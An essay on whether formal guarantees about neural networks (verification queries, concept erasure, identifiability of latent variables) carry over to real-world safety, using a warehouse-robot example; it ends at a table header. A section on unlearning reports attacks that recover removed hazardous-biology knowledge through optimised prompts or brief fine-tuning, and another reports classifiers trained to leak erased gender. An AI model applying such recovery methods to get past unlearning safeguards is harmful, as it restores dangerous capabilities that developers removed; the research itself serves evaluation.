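# Do formal guarantees about learned representations carry over to real-world safety?

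## What a formal guarantee about a neural network says

A formal guarantee about a neural network is a statement about the network as a mathematical object, proved under stated assumptions. Researchers work on such guarantees because a test covers only the inputs that someone tried, while a proof can cover infinitely many. Safety, however, concerns people and things in the world, so engineers need further claims, called bridging assumptions, to connect the proof to safety. Whether formal guarantees carry over to real-world safety depends largely on whether these assumptions, which the proof does not contain, hold.

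A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. It might turn the brightness of every pixel in a camera image into a score for each action a robot could take. Each layer of the network computes an intermediate list. It does so by multiplying the previous layer's numbers by weights, adding them up and applying a simple operation, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a large set of examples, so nobody writes the resulting rule by hand. The numbers that a layer computes for an input are that input's representation. Part of a representation may track a concept, meaning a distinction people draw among situations, such as whether a person is present. It may then serve as a latent variable, which is a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations but doesn't observe directly. For example, a camera system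 has to infer from pixels whether a person is present.

A proof about a network also needs a specification, a world model and a verifier. The specification is the formal statement of what the system must or must not do. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series of briefs from a policy centre at Georgetown University, uses the word more broadly, for the whole task of conveying to a machine what its designers want. Designers can describe an image tile with a traffic light in it fairly precisely, but for many tasks they struggle to express their intentions mathematically. The world model is the mathematical description of the environment that the proof assumes. It may be only a range of permitted inputs, or it may describe how the system's actions change its surroundings, as in the Guaranteed Safe AI framework, a 2024 proposal for AI systems that come with safety proofs. The verifier is the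 procedure that proves or checks that the system meets its specification within the world model. If it succeeds, the checkable record of the result is called a certificate.

### The verification query

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write out the standard problem. Let f be a network that takes m numbers to n numbers, let P be a condition on inputs and let Q be a condition on outputs. The statement to prove is:

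for every x in ℝᵐ, P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

The property holds if the output meets Q whenever the input meets P. Verifiers negate the property and search for a counterexample, an x for which P(x) is true and Q(f(x)) is false. If the verifier finds one, the property is false. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property and reports the query as "unsatisfiable".

The field's oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu, consists of networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid a collision. Each network takes five measurements, including the distance and angle to an intruding aircraft, and selects one of five advisories. Under Property 3, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. Here P is a set of intervals on the five measurements, and Q is a constraint on which advisory the network selects. In another common property, local robustness,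 P is a small neighbourhood around one known input, and Q is the constraint that the output hardly changes.

A verifier can settle such a statement without trying inputs one by one. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) describes one method, abstract interpretation, which passes a whole set of inputs through the layers together. Take a one-neuron network that computes max(0, a − b), with a between 0 and 1 and b between 2 and 3. The difference must lie between −3 and −1, so the output is 0 for all of the infinitely many permitted inputs. The bounds can be too loose, however. If a network computes a − a with a between 0 and 1, naive interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1, although the true value is always 0. Many verifiers therefore split the input region into smaller pieces and bound each one again, which tightens the result but takes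 longer.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters, and the largest network in the competition has 138 million. But size alone is a poor guide to how hard a query is. Some queries on the largest network let only a single pixel vary, while the transformer benchmark uses networks cut down to two or three layers to make them tractable. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) reports that existing verifiers still cannot handle the large pretrained models that now steer some robots.

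Verifiers, like other programs, have bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools in the competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and an unfinished tool called Agate gave 955. The runner-up, which its makers built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, had none listed.

Most queries constrain only inputs and outputs. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) extends the standard query language so that queries can also refer to values inside the network. This lets engineers put a condition on a representation directly into P or Q.

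### Three kinds of guarantee

The verification query gives a worst-case guarantee, which holds for every input that meets P, however unlikely. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a National Science Foundation workshop organised by Rajeev Alur, describes such guarantees as strong but hard to obtain, because verifiers scale badly and the proofs need assumptions about the environment.

A probabilistic guarantee permits exceptions and bounds how common they are. Corsi and colleagues prove one for a robot. Their verifier, which makes random choices as it runs, marks out a certified region of inputs. With probability at least δ over those choices, at most a fraction ρ of the region's volume is in fact unsafe. Outside the region, a filter checks the robot's actions as it runs and replaces unsafe ones. A fraction of volume is still not a frequency of accidents, because a robot visits some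 states far more often than others. The bound on the rate of safety violations is therefore a product:

violation rate ≤ ρ × d × μ

Here μ is the share of the input space that the certified region covers, and d is the highest density with which the robot visits any state, relative to visits spread evenly. If ρ is 1 in 1,000, μ is 0.9 and d is 20, the bound is 1.8 per cent, eighteen times ρ. The value of d depends on where the robot works and what it does there, so it cannot be found by analysing the network alone. *Science of Safe AI* notes more generally that probabilistic methods assume a distribution of inputs, work poorly when that distribution shifts and can miss rare events.

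Identifiability guarantees concern a model's latent variables. A class of models is identifiable if any two models in it that produce the same distribution of observations also have the same latent variables, up to a stated ambiguity such as reordering or rescaling. If a theorem of this kind covers a camera system with a "person nearby" variable, every model in the class that fits the observations equally well contains that variable in some form, so it is not an accident of one training run. The theorem does not establish that the robot acts on the variable or that the variable is on when a person is there.

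### Smith's argument and the moonrise

On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack. The radar had picked up its own signals reflected from the rising moon, which none of its designers had considered. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) gives the reported certainty as 99.9 per cent and notes that accounts of the reaction range from a calm check of the system to near panic. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which draws on a once-secret history of the warning systems, the staff quickly recognised the report as false. Scientists fixed the fault within weeks.

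The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith built an argument on this case in *The Limits of Correctness*, a talk to a congress of physicians against nuclear war (Smith, 1985). He starts from the fact that anyone who designs a computer system first models the problem, and every model leaves out most of the world. A model of drug absorption, for example, includes the patient's weight but not their taste in music. Designers then use the model's terms to write a specification of the desired behaviour and a program meant to produce it. A proof of correctness shows that any system that obeys the program will satisfy the specification. It therefore compares two descriptions based on the same model, without checking that model against the world in which the system acts. Smith proposed that computer scientists stop using the word "correctness" for such proofs and use "relative consistency"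 instead.

In the moonrise case, the program could have matched its specification perfectly even though both would have relied on a model of the sky that left out the moon. Smith saw no reason to think that proving that match would have revealed the omission. Simulation has the same limit, because programmers build the simulated world from the same model.

A specification can also fail to match what its author wants. Smith gives the example of a program that must find factors A and B of a number C, so that A × B = C. A program that always returns 1 and C meets this specification, giving 1 and 14 for 14. If the author adds that neither factor may be 1, the program can return −1 and −14. Ordinary objects are even harder to specify. Specifying a refrigerator by its temperature, wattage, cost and volume allows a cold plastic bag and excludes a good refrigerator while someone runs a toaster inside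 it. The software safety researcher Nancy Leveson reached a similar view from accidents. In a column that the blogger egdaylight quotes, she writes that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements."

Part of Smith's case is out of date. In 1985 verification could handle programs of a few hundred lines, while the planned American missile defence system needed at least ten million, and Smith counted this gap as a separate obstacle. Verifiers are now far more powerful, but the argument about models still applies because a faster proof relates the same two descriptions. That argument shows only that a proof alone cannot establish safety in the world, and other evidence may still support the missing step. Smith acknowledged this, saying that people come to trust programs mainly because the programs have worked for a long time where they are used, and that a proof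 is added insurance.

Neural network researchers have since described a similar but narrower gap, between the lists of numbers a network handles and the objects, such as cars and lanes, that the program around it handles. Cordeiro and colleagues write the complete solution as u(f(e(p))), where e encodes an object p as numbers, f is the network and u decodes the result. A proof about f covers only the middle step. *Vehicle* (2024) calls this the embedding gap. It presents a tool of the same name that links proofs about the network to proofs about the surrounding program, and uses it to close the gap for a simulated car controller. The paper calls this example a toy, and the dynamics of a real road are far more complicated. Closing the embedding gap still leaves Smith's gap between the mathematical model of the road and the real road.

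*The Moonrise Problem*, an essay on an online forum, offers a more ambitious reply. It grants that program verification would not have helped in 1960, then asks what one would have to prove about a latent variable inside a learned model for a warning system based on it to work even in situations nobody had planned for. The essay assumes a system that already predicts raw data well in new conditions, and calls for two theorems. One would show that the pattern behind the variable is real, in the sense that any better model must agree with the pattern wherever the pattern has predicted correctly. The other would show that a wide range of predictors, ideally including the human brain, would represent that variable separately from everything else. With both, engineers would have grounds to match the variable to the human concept of a nuclear attack. The essay is a sketch and proves neither theorem.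 It also concedes that human concepts can break down, as "car" and "truck" would if manufacturers began to sell every vehicle in between. Still, it replaces Smith's blanket objection with specific claims that researchers can try to prove or refute.

### A robot that stops for people

A warehouse robot shows where the assumptions enter. Its network takes a camera image x and computes, in one of its layers, a "person nearby" variable h(x), which is either on or off. Engineers have proved the following:

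for every image x, if h(x) is on, then f(x) = stop

Xie and colleagues study a similar property. Nobody can write "the car must brake when a stop sign appears" as a condition on pixels, because that would mean describing every possible stop sign. They therefore train a second network g to recognise stop signs and prove that whenever g outputs "yes", the driving network outputs "decelerate". They advise training g on different data from the driving network, so that the two do not share systematic errors. Even then, the proof only relates the outputs of the two networks, so it does not guarantee that the car brakes at a stop sign g fails to recognise.

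To conclude that the robot is safe around people, the engineers need five bridging assumptions.

- The representation's property governs behaviour. Once the variable has triggered a stop, no other part of the network or the controller sets the wheels moving again.
- The learned variable is the human concept. It is on whenever a person is in fact nearby, including a person who is crouching or half hidden by a shelf.
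- The specification captures what people want. Stopping has to be the right response, which it may not be if the robot stops across a fire exit. Participants in the workshop behind *Science of Safe AI* found no single definition of safety and agreed that the harm in an action depends on its context.
- The world model fits the world. The floor gives the grip that the engineers assumed, and people walk no faster than the model allows.
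- The running system is the one that was proved. Many verifiers treat a network as a function on exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds at every step. Roy and colleagues accept that such proofs may fail for the real program, and their query language makes the author of a query authorise them explicitly. Bugs in software that engineers had already verified belong here too.

If the robot meets people 10,000 times a year and the variable stays off in 1 encounter in 1,000, about 10 encounters a year are unprotected. If new lighting in the warehouse raises the miss rate to 1 in 50, the number rises to about 200. The proof is still correct, because it places a condition only on images for which the variable is on. The variable is off in a missed encounter, so the proven statement is true whatever the robot does, and it would also be true of a network whose variable never came on.

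Engineers can avoid some of this by choosing a different variable. Corsi and colleagues use a large pretrained model to interpret images and instructions, but a small network with two layers of 32 units chooses the action, using the large model's signal and readings from simple sensors. They state the safety property in terms of those readings, and it must hold for every signal the large model could send, including one based on a hallucination. In their indoor tests, the readings are eleven laser distances, which can show that something is close without a learned concept of a person. The guarantee therefore depends much less on the assumption about the learned variable. However, the method covers only dangers that the sensors measure, and the eleven distances span only the half-circle in front of the robot.

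### A bound on the chance of harm

The five assumptions combine in a simple inequality. Call them A₁ to A₅, and suppose that together they imply safety. Harm can then occur only if at least one of them fails, and so:

P(harm) ≤ P(A₁ fails) + P(A₂ fails) + P(A₃ fails) + P(A₄ fails) + P(A₅ fails)

This is Boole's inequality, also known as the union bound. It holds even when the failures are dependent, as they are here, since a change of lighting in the world causes an error in the learned variable. Where failures overlap, the sum counts them more than once and overstates the risk.

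In the robot example, if each assumption other than the one about the learned variable fails in 1 encounter in 10,000, the bound before the lighting changes is 0.0004 + 0.001 = 0.0014 per encounter, or at most 14 harmful encounters a year on average. If the other terms stay the same, the new lighting raises the bound to 0.0204, or 204 a year. Even if the other assumptions never failed, the bound would still be 200 a year. The actual number of injuries would probably be far lower, since people usually step out of the way.

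The numbers in this sum are hard to estimate. Engineers can estimate the miss rate by labelling recorded encounters, but the estimate is good only for conditions like those in the recordings. It is much less clear how to measure the chance that a specification fails to capture what people want. A valid proof adds nothing to the sum. If the verifier may have made a mistake, as eight of the thirteen in the 2026 competition did at least once, the chance of that is added too.

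## Whether removing a concept from a representation removes it from behaviour

Concept erasure means editing a network's representations so that predictors of a chosen kind can no longer infer a concept, such as a person's gender, from them. A company that screens job applications might run each one through a language model, erase gender from the resulting representation and train a hiring classifier on what is left, hoping that the classifier's decisions will ignore gender. The company would be relying on the first bridging assumption, that a representation's property governs behaviour. Researchers have proved when this assumption holds for some kinds of classifier and when it fails.

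### Information relative to a class of predictors

Let X be a representation and Z a concept with two values. Mutual information, written I(X; Z), measures how much X reveals about Z to an observer with unlimited computing power. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, use a weaker measure called V-information, which allows the observer only a family V of predictors. Each predictor q gives a probability for each value of Z, and pays a penalty of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true value. The lowest average penalty that the family can achieve is:

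H_V(Z | X) = min over q in V of the average of −log₂ q(Z | X)

H_V(Z) is the lowest average penalty for predictors that ignore X. V-information is the improvement that X makes possible:

I_V(X → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | X)

An editing function h guards a representation X against a concept Z, to within ε, if I_V(h(X) → Z) < ε. Here I_V measures how much the best model in a family V can reduce its average loss in predicting Z by using h(X). In most of this work, V consists of log-linear models, such as logistic regression, which add up weighted inputs and convert the total into a probability. For example, if Z is gender and half the applicants are women, predicting 50–50 for everyone gives a loss of one bit per person. With ε = 0.01, the best logistic regression using h(X) would reduce that loss by less than 0.01 bits.

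*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) shows that no linear predictor of a concept can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if the average representation is the same for every value of the concept. The method, also called LEACE, makes these averages equal while changing the representations as little as possible. Representations for different values of the concept can still differ in every other way.

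### Four clusters and two theorems

Suppose the data are split equally among the points (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), and the concept is the sign of the product of the coordinates. The sign is positive at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and negative at the other two. Both groups average (0, 0), so no log-linear model does better than a 50–50 guess and the V-information is zero.

We can now train a linear classifier with four classes, one for each quadrant. Its scores are the dot products of the input with the weight vectors α(1, 1), α(−1, 1), α(−1, −1) and α(1, −1). At the point (1, 1) the scores are 2α, 0, −2α and 0. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, and the correct quadrant's probability is 78 per cent if α is 1 and 99.5 per cent if α is 3. The predicted label therefore identifies the quadrant. A second linear model that receives this label can map two of the quadrants to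 "positive" and the other two to "negative". This recovers the concept exactly, so the V-information has risen from zero to one bit.

Ordinary mutual information cannot rise in this way. If a prediction Ŷ depends on X alone, then I(Ŷ; Z) ≤ I(X; Z) by the data-processing inequality. In the example, I(X; Z) was one bit from the start, but a linear model could not use that bit because it cannot multiply the two coordinates. Choosing the largest of four scores is a non-linear step that supplies the part of the calculation the linear model lacks. The inequality can fail for V-information whenever such a step, followed by a predictor in V, amounts to a predictor outside V.

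Ravfogel and colleagues generalise the example. Suppose that flat boundaries divide the space into K regions and that all the data in any one region share the same value of the concept. Then, however well h guards the data against log-linear models, there is a K-class softmax classifier whose predicted labels carry almost a full bit about the concept. The theorem shows only that such a classifier exists, and a classifier trained for an ordinary task may leak much less.

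For linear classifiers with two classes, a guarantee about the representation does carry over to the predictions, but this has been proved only for discretized models, which round every probability to one of two values, δ or 1 − δ. If every such model can extract less than ε of information about a concept from the edited representation, then the classifier's predictions also reveal less than ε about it. The proof relies on the fact that two discretized models in sequence amount to a single discretized model, so one could already have inferred from the edited representation anything that one could infer from the prediction.

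The loss of a discretized model depends only on how often it is right, so the theorem requires that no linear boundary separate the groups better than chance. The four clusters fail that requirement because a line that cuts off the corner (1, 1) sorts three of the four points correctly. A two-class classifier that flags only this corner leaks 0.31 bits about the concept, since the concept is always positive for flagged points and positive for a third of the rest. Having only two classes is therefore not enough to prevent leakage when the guarantee covers ordinary log-linear models.

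Another of their results is easier to apply. If the two groups are equally large and no linear model can predict the group with accuracy more than ε above chance, then a two-class classifier's predictions differ between the groups by at most 4ε, summed over both classes. With ε = 0.02, this total is at most 0.08, so the shares of men and women who receive a positive decision differ by at most 4 percentage points.

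### Tests on trained networks

Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on BERT, a language model, using its representations of short biographies labelled with gender and profession. They removed gender with an earlier linear method, RLACE, after which logistic regression predicted it no more than 2 percentage points better than always guessing the more common gender. They then trained classifiers to tell apart 15 random pairs of professions, and the predictions revealed very little about gender. Two-class classifiers trained specifically to leak gender revealed more, though less than the unedited representations did. When such classifiers had 4 to 8 classes, their labels were enough to recover gender almost completely. The researchers had optimised these labels to carry gender rather than to match professions, so the test shows what a hostile user could do.

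Gender can also return when nobody is trying to recover it. Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to the same kind of biographies and measured how much better a profession classifier recognised members of one gender than the other. The gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. But when they refitted the classifier on the edited representations, accuracy rose to 78.1 per cent and the gap rose to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the reduction. This is consistent with the theorem, because LEACE equalises averages over the whole population, while the gap compares men and women within each profession.

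Linear erasure can still change behaviour considerably. The same researchers removed parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of a LLaMA language model with 7 billion parameters. This raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, whereas removing random directions left it at 0.69. The model evidently relied on information that linear predictors could detect, as one would expect if networks store concepts as directions (the linear representation hypothesis). In BERT, however, linear predictors identify parts of speech best in the earlier layers, while removing parts of speech did the most damage in layer 11. So finding a concept in a layer is a poor guide to whether the model's behaviour depends on it there.

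More recent measurements show how much information about a concept can remain despite a linear guarantee. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to face images represented by four vision models, for 85 pairs of attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones. It scored each predictor by the chance that it ranks a random face with the attribute above a random face without it, so 0.5 is guessing. On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear predictor scored exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new faces, linear predictors scored 0.538 to 0.554, because averages that match in one sample match only roughly in another. Small neural networks scored 0.863 to 0.903.

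### Erasure against every predictor

Full statistical independence closes the gap that the four clusters expose. If an edited representation X′ is independent of Z, then for any function g:

P(g(X′) = y | Z = z) = P(g(X′) = y)

The set of representations that lead to output y is equally likely for either value of the concept. The result covers classifiers with any number of classes and later layers retrained after the edit. It requires that the inputs come from the same distribution and that the later computation receives no other information about the concept.

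He and colleagues give an example in which extra information breaks the protection. Let W and Z be independent fair coin flips, and let X′ be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Then X′ alone reveals nothing about Z, but anyone who also knows W can work out Z exactly. They also prove a result for when W is instead a task label statistically associated with Z. In that case, any representation that is independent of Z but still useful for predicting W must reveal something about Z among people with the same W.

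One test of this problem applied LEACE, the linear method, to 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The authorised task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the private fact was whether the patient had a chest tube. Of the images with a tube, 88 per cent showed a collapsed lung, against 11 per cent of the rest. After LEACE, an attack on the representations scored 0.804 at detecting tubes. This was below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone, so a common privacy audit would have passed the data. Yet among patients with the same diagnosis, non-linear attacks still scored 0.771. LEACE also lowered the score of a linear model for the authorised diagnosis from 0.907 to 0.731. A modified eraser, which removes only the differences between patients with the same diagnosis, raised that score to 0.865, but non-linear attacks still scored 0.767.

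*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows that even perfectly erasing a concept Z from a representation X limits how much of X can be kept. An edited representation that is independent of Z can keep at most H(X | Z) bits of information about X, where H(X | Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Z is known. With eight equally likely representations, four for each value of the concept, the original carries three bits and the edited version can keep at most two. The eraser reaches this limit by pairing each representation from one group with one from the other and giving both the same output. The paper assumes a finite number of possible representations, and the pairing works only if one knows how likely each of them is.

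Real representations are continuous and nobody knows their exact distribution, so researchers have to train non-linear erasers on samples. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) still described the task as "largely an open problem". *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) found that the best earlier methods left the concept 8 to 14 percentage points more predictable than chance. The paper's own method, Obliviator, minimises a measure of dependence that is zero only when two variables are independent. After erasure with Obliviator, the predictors tested did about as well as chance, but accuracy on the main task often fell considerably.

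In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) reduced that loss of other information. They train an encoder to produce a representation independent of the concept, together with a decoder that must reconstruct the original from this representation and the concept's value. On BERT representations of biographies, their method kept about 74 per cent accuracy on professions when gender accuracy was roughly at chance, against 61 per cent for the better version of Obliviator. They also prove that an encoder that achieves both perfect reconstruction and perfect independence preserves as much information as any eraser can. The proof assumes that everything else in the representation is independent of the concept, but profession is rarely independent of gender. It also applies only to an encoder that meets both conditions, and training may not produce one.

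In practice, the evidence that a non-linear eraser has worked is that several trained predictors failed to recover the concept. This is much better than a guarantee against linear predictors alone, but it does not prove that the concept is gone. Belrose and colleagues note that a representation could in principle contain a concept in an encrypted form that no feasible predictor would detect. They conjecture that hiding a concept from every non-linear predictor without ruining the representation is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

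### Guarantees for fair representations

The same mathematics underlies attempts to build fair representations. A regulator or data owner would transform records about people once, so that any classifier others later trained on them would be fair. One common standard, demographic parity, requires a classifier to give positive decisions to the same share of each group. If the transformed data are independent of group membership, every classifier trained on them meets this standard, even one built by someone who wants to discriminate. If they are only approximately independent, the largest gap that any classifier can produce between the groups' shares equals the total variation distance between the two groups' transformed data. This distance is the most that the probability of a record falling in a particular set of representations can differ between the two groups.

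These statements hold for one distribution of people. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves that no useful representation can guarantee demographic parity for every distribution. Unless a classifier gives everyone the same decision, some member of one group gets a different decision from some member of the other. In a population made up only of people like these two, in equal numbers, the gap between the groups' rates of favourable decisions is as large as possible.

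That population is extreme, but ordinary shifts also weaken the guarantee. Suppose a bank's representation records only whether an applicant's income is high or low, and half of group A and half of group D have high incomes. Every lending rule based only on that representation then satisfies demographic parity. At another branch, 80 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group D have high incomes. With the same representation, a rule that approves everyone with a high income now produces a gap of 40 percentage points in approval rates. The gap can grow by at most the sum of the shifts within the two groups, here 30 points for A and 10 for D. A guarantee can therefore still limit the gap after a small change in the population, if someone can bound that change.

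Equalized odds, another standard, requires a classifier to make each kind of error equally often in both groups. A representation that guarantees this for one task may not do so for another, even when the population stays the same. If a representation allows perfect predictions of both loan repayment and course completion, someone could use the repayment classifier to predict course completion, or the reverse. Each classifier's error rates on the other task would then have to be equal across the groups. Lechner and colleagues show that this is possible only if the groups have equal success rates in each task (leaving aside tasks whose correct answers are identical or exact opposites). A designer who wants this guarantee therefore needs to know the task in advance.

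*Fair Representation* (2021) is more favourable about the same limits, showing that a representation can exactly satisfy seven group-fairness standards whenever they are compatible with one another, and can guarantee approximate versions of all seven when they are not. Experiments also support a modest benefit. Akbari and colleagues found that erasing race from representations of social-media posts narrowed the demographic parity gap of a sentiment classifier. But the more they skewed the sample used for erasure, the more erasure reduced accuracy.

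### Whether language models relearn what they have lost

Unlearning methods try to remove particular knowledge from a language model, such as facts useful for making biological weapons, without retraining it from scratch. Some, such as RMU, push the representations in one layer away from their usual values. Developers judge success mainly by whether the model stops answering questions about the targeted knowledge, but the information can remain in the model, and later training can make it usable again.

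*SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, concluded that methods based on reversing the usual training tend to suppress knowledge without erasing it. In one attack it describes, researchers recovered 54 per cent of the removed knowledge just by adding optimised text to the prompt. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tested models from three unlearning methods, including RMU. After 200 steps of further training, with eight examples per step, the models regained nearly all of their performance on a test of hazardous biology. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that further training on a small number of related examples restored the knowledge fully, but training on unrelated examples did not.

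If a model recovers removed knowledge after further training, the result is hard to interpret when the training data contain the answers, since they could be taught to a model that had never known them. *BLADE* (2026), for example, retrained its models on the entire set of removed data. Its unlearning method, which had scored best of eight on one benchmark, was less effective after this retraining, but that alone does not show that the knowledge had survived inside the model.

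Two other experiments avoid the problem, and their results are more encouraging. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) removed five topics from a model, retrained it on two of them and tested it on the other three. The model answered 3 of 60 questions correctly after 200 steps of retraining and 9 of 60 after 1,000. With an older method meant to resist relearning, accuracy on the removed facts rose to 58 per cent. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) retrained each unlearned model on a tenth of the removed data and compared it with a model that had never seen that data. The best variant stayed close to the comparison model throughout. Relearning is therefore not inevitable, but both experiments tried particular attacks with limited training, so they do not bound what a more determined attacker could recover.

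## Whether a network's internal variables can be uniquely identified

Unlike erasure methods, which start from a labelled concept, a proof about an internal variable starts from the variable. The warehouse robot's engineers picked one quantity in one layer and named it "person nearby" before they proved anything. But a layer's numbers can be combined in infinitely many ways, many of which describe the data equally well. Before the engineers can use the proof to draw conclusions about people, they have to show that their variable is not an arbitrary choice among these descriptions, which is a question for the theory of identifiability. They also have to show that the network computes with the variable, which is a question for the theory of causal abstraction.

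### Two descriptions of the same data

Suppose that two hidden quantities, z₁ and z₂, determine every image from the robot's camera. They are independent, and each follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with average 0 and variance 1. A person is nearby whenever z₁ is positive, and z₂ stands for the lighting. Now rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

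Suppose z₁ and z₂ are independent standard normal variables, and rotating the point (z₁, z₂) about the origin gives (u₁, u₂). The joint density of z₁ and z₂ is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotation preserves that distance, so u₁ and u₂ are also independent standard normal variables. If one model generates images by applying a function g to (z₁, z₂), a second model can start from (u₁, u₂), rotate them back and apply g. Both models produce the same images with the same frequencies, so no amount of image data can distinguish them.

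The two models would protect people very differently. z₁ is positive on one half of the plane, and u₁ is positive on a half turned by 45 degrees. Their signs differ in two 45-degree wedges, a quarter of the plane, so they match in only 75 per cent of cases. If training produces u₁, and the engineers prove that the robot stops whenever u₁ is positive, u₁ will still be negative in a quarter of encounters with people, or 2,500 of the robot's 10,000 a year. With four variables mixed in equal parts, the signs match in only 67 per cent of cases.

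The bell curve is an especially bad case. If z₁ and z₂ were spread evenly between −1 and 1, the data would fill a square, and rotation would turn it into a diamond. A large u₁ would then force u₂ to be near zero, so a model that requires independent variables could rule out the rotated pair. This works when the observations are a linear mixture of the hidden variables, but camera images are not linear mixtures. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what evidence supports which claims about a network's internals, cites proofs from 1999 and 2019 that recovering hidden variables from unlabelled data is impossible without additional structure.

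### Assumptions that rule out rotations

In symbols, if θ is a complete model, including its latent variables, and P_θ(X) is the distribution of observations it produces, identifiability means that:

P_θ(X) = P_θ′(X) ⟹ θ ∼ θ′

Here two models are equivalent under ∼ if they differ only by the permitted ambiguity. To prove such a statement, researchers add an assumption that the rotated variables would violate. The two-variable example shows how each common assumption works.

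- Auxiliary labels. Suppose each image comes with a label for the day or night shift, and the hidden variables are independent within each shift. If z₁ has variance 1 by day and 4 at night, while z₂ always has variance 1, then u₁ and u₂ have a covariance of (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5 at night. They are no longer independent, so the model rejects them. Only rotations by multiples of 90 degrees survive, and these merely swap the variables or flip their signs.
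- Time structure. Suppose z₁ changes slowly, with a correlation of 0.9 between one moment and the next, and z₂ changes quickly, with a correlation of 0.1. Neither helps to predict the other. But u₁ at one moment has a correlation of −0.4 with u₂ at the next.
- Interventions. If a person walks into view while the lighting stays the same, z₁ changes and z₂ does not. Both u₁ and u₂ change.
- Sparsity. If switching on a lamp affects only z₂, the original description needs one causal link from the lamp, while the rotated description needs two. A method that prefers the fewest links chooses the original.

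For non-linear mixtures, the theorems need stronger versions of these assumptions, such as more labels with larger differences between them. The data must also contain the relevant variation. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues describe a method that learns from pairs of texts that differ in some concepts. It provably recovers sentiment if some pairs differ only in sentiment, but if sentiment and topic always change together, it cannot separate them. Similarly, if everyone in the warehouse recordings wears a yellow vest, no theorem can guarantee that a network will separate "person" from "vest".

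Some ambiguity remains even when the assumptions hold. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) illustrates this with an electrical circuit with temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V. The strongest theorems recover the variables up to reordering and rescaling, so a successful method might return (2T, −R, 0.5I, 3V). Weaker theorems also allow each variable to be replaced by a nonlinear function of itself, such as R³ for R. The weakest allow any invertible linear mixture of the variables, including the 45-degree rotation. A model described as "identifiable" could therefore still have its variables mixed by this rotation unless the theorem's equivalence relation excludes it.

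Even with the strongest result, the engineers still have to work out which variable concerns people and which sign means that a person is there. If they get the sign wrong, the robot stops whenever the floor is empty. There may also be no single correct list of variables. In the circuit, temperature determines resistance, and current and resistance together determine voltage, so temperature and current alone carry as much information as all four variables, and the right level of detail depends on the task.

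### How many labels it takes to name the variables

Images don't come with concept names, so someone has to label some of them and find the learned variable that matches each concept. *Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane, 2025) proves how many labels are enough. It assumes that the learned variables M₁, …, M_d already match the true causes of the data, up to reordering and a separate transformation of each one, and that the human concepts C₁, …, C_d do too. Each concept then depends on exactly one learned variable. The method predicts each concept from all the variables, with a penalty that pushes the coefficients of irrelevant variables to zero, and then picks the variable with the largest coefficients.

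To estimate the coefficients to within an error E, it is enough to have n labelled examples, where:

n ≥ 64c²σ²(p + √(8p log(d/δ)) + 8 log(d/δ)) / E²

Here p is the number of features that describe each variable, σ is the size of the noise in the labels and δ is the allowed chance of failure. The constant c is larger when the learned variables are more correlated. Finding the right match requires E to be at most half the size of the true coefficients. With ten variables, one feature each, a true coefficient of 1, noise of 0.1, c = 4.4 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the formula gives about 2,500 labels. With 1,000 variables it gives about 4,500, because d, the number of variables, appears only inside a logarithm.

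The theorem also requires the correlation between any two learned variables to be below 1/14, or about 0.07. In a warehouse where most people work by day, the correlation between the variables for people and daylight would probably be higher than this. A second theorem covers more general transformations, but it shows only that the match becomes correct as the number of labels grows without limit, and it doesn't give a number that would be enough.

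Fokkema and colleagues needed far fewer labels in their experiments than the formula suggests, even when the variables were more strongly correlated. The table gives the share of variables that the linear version of their method matched to the wrong concept. DMS-VAE, iVAE and CITRIS-VAE are methods for learning the variables before this matching. The last column gives the average share of each concept's variation that its matched variable explains.

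| Learned variables | 10 labels | 20 labels | 100 labels | 1,000 labels | 10,000 labels | Variation explained (10,000 labels) |
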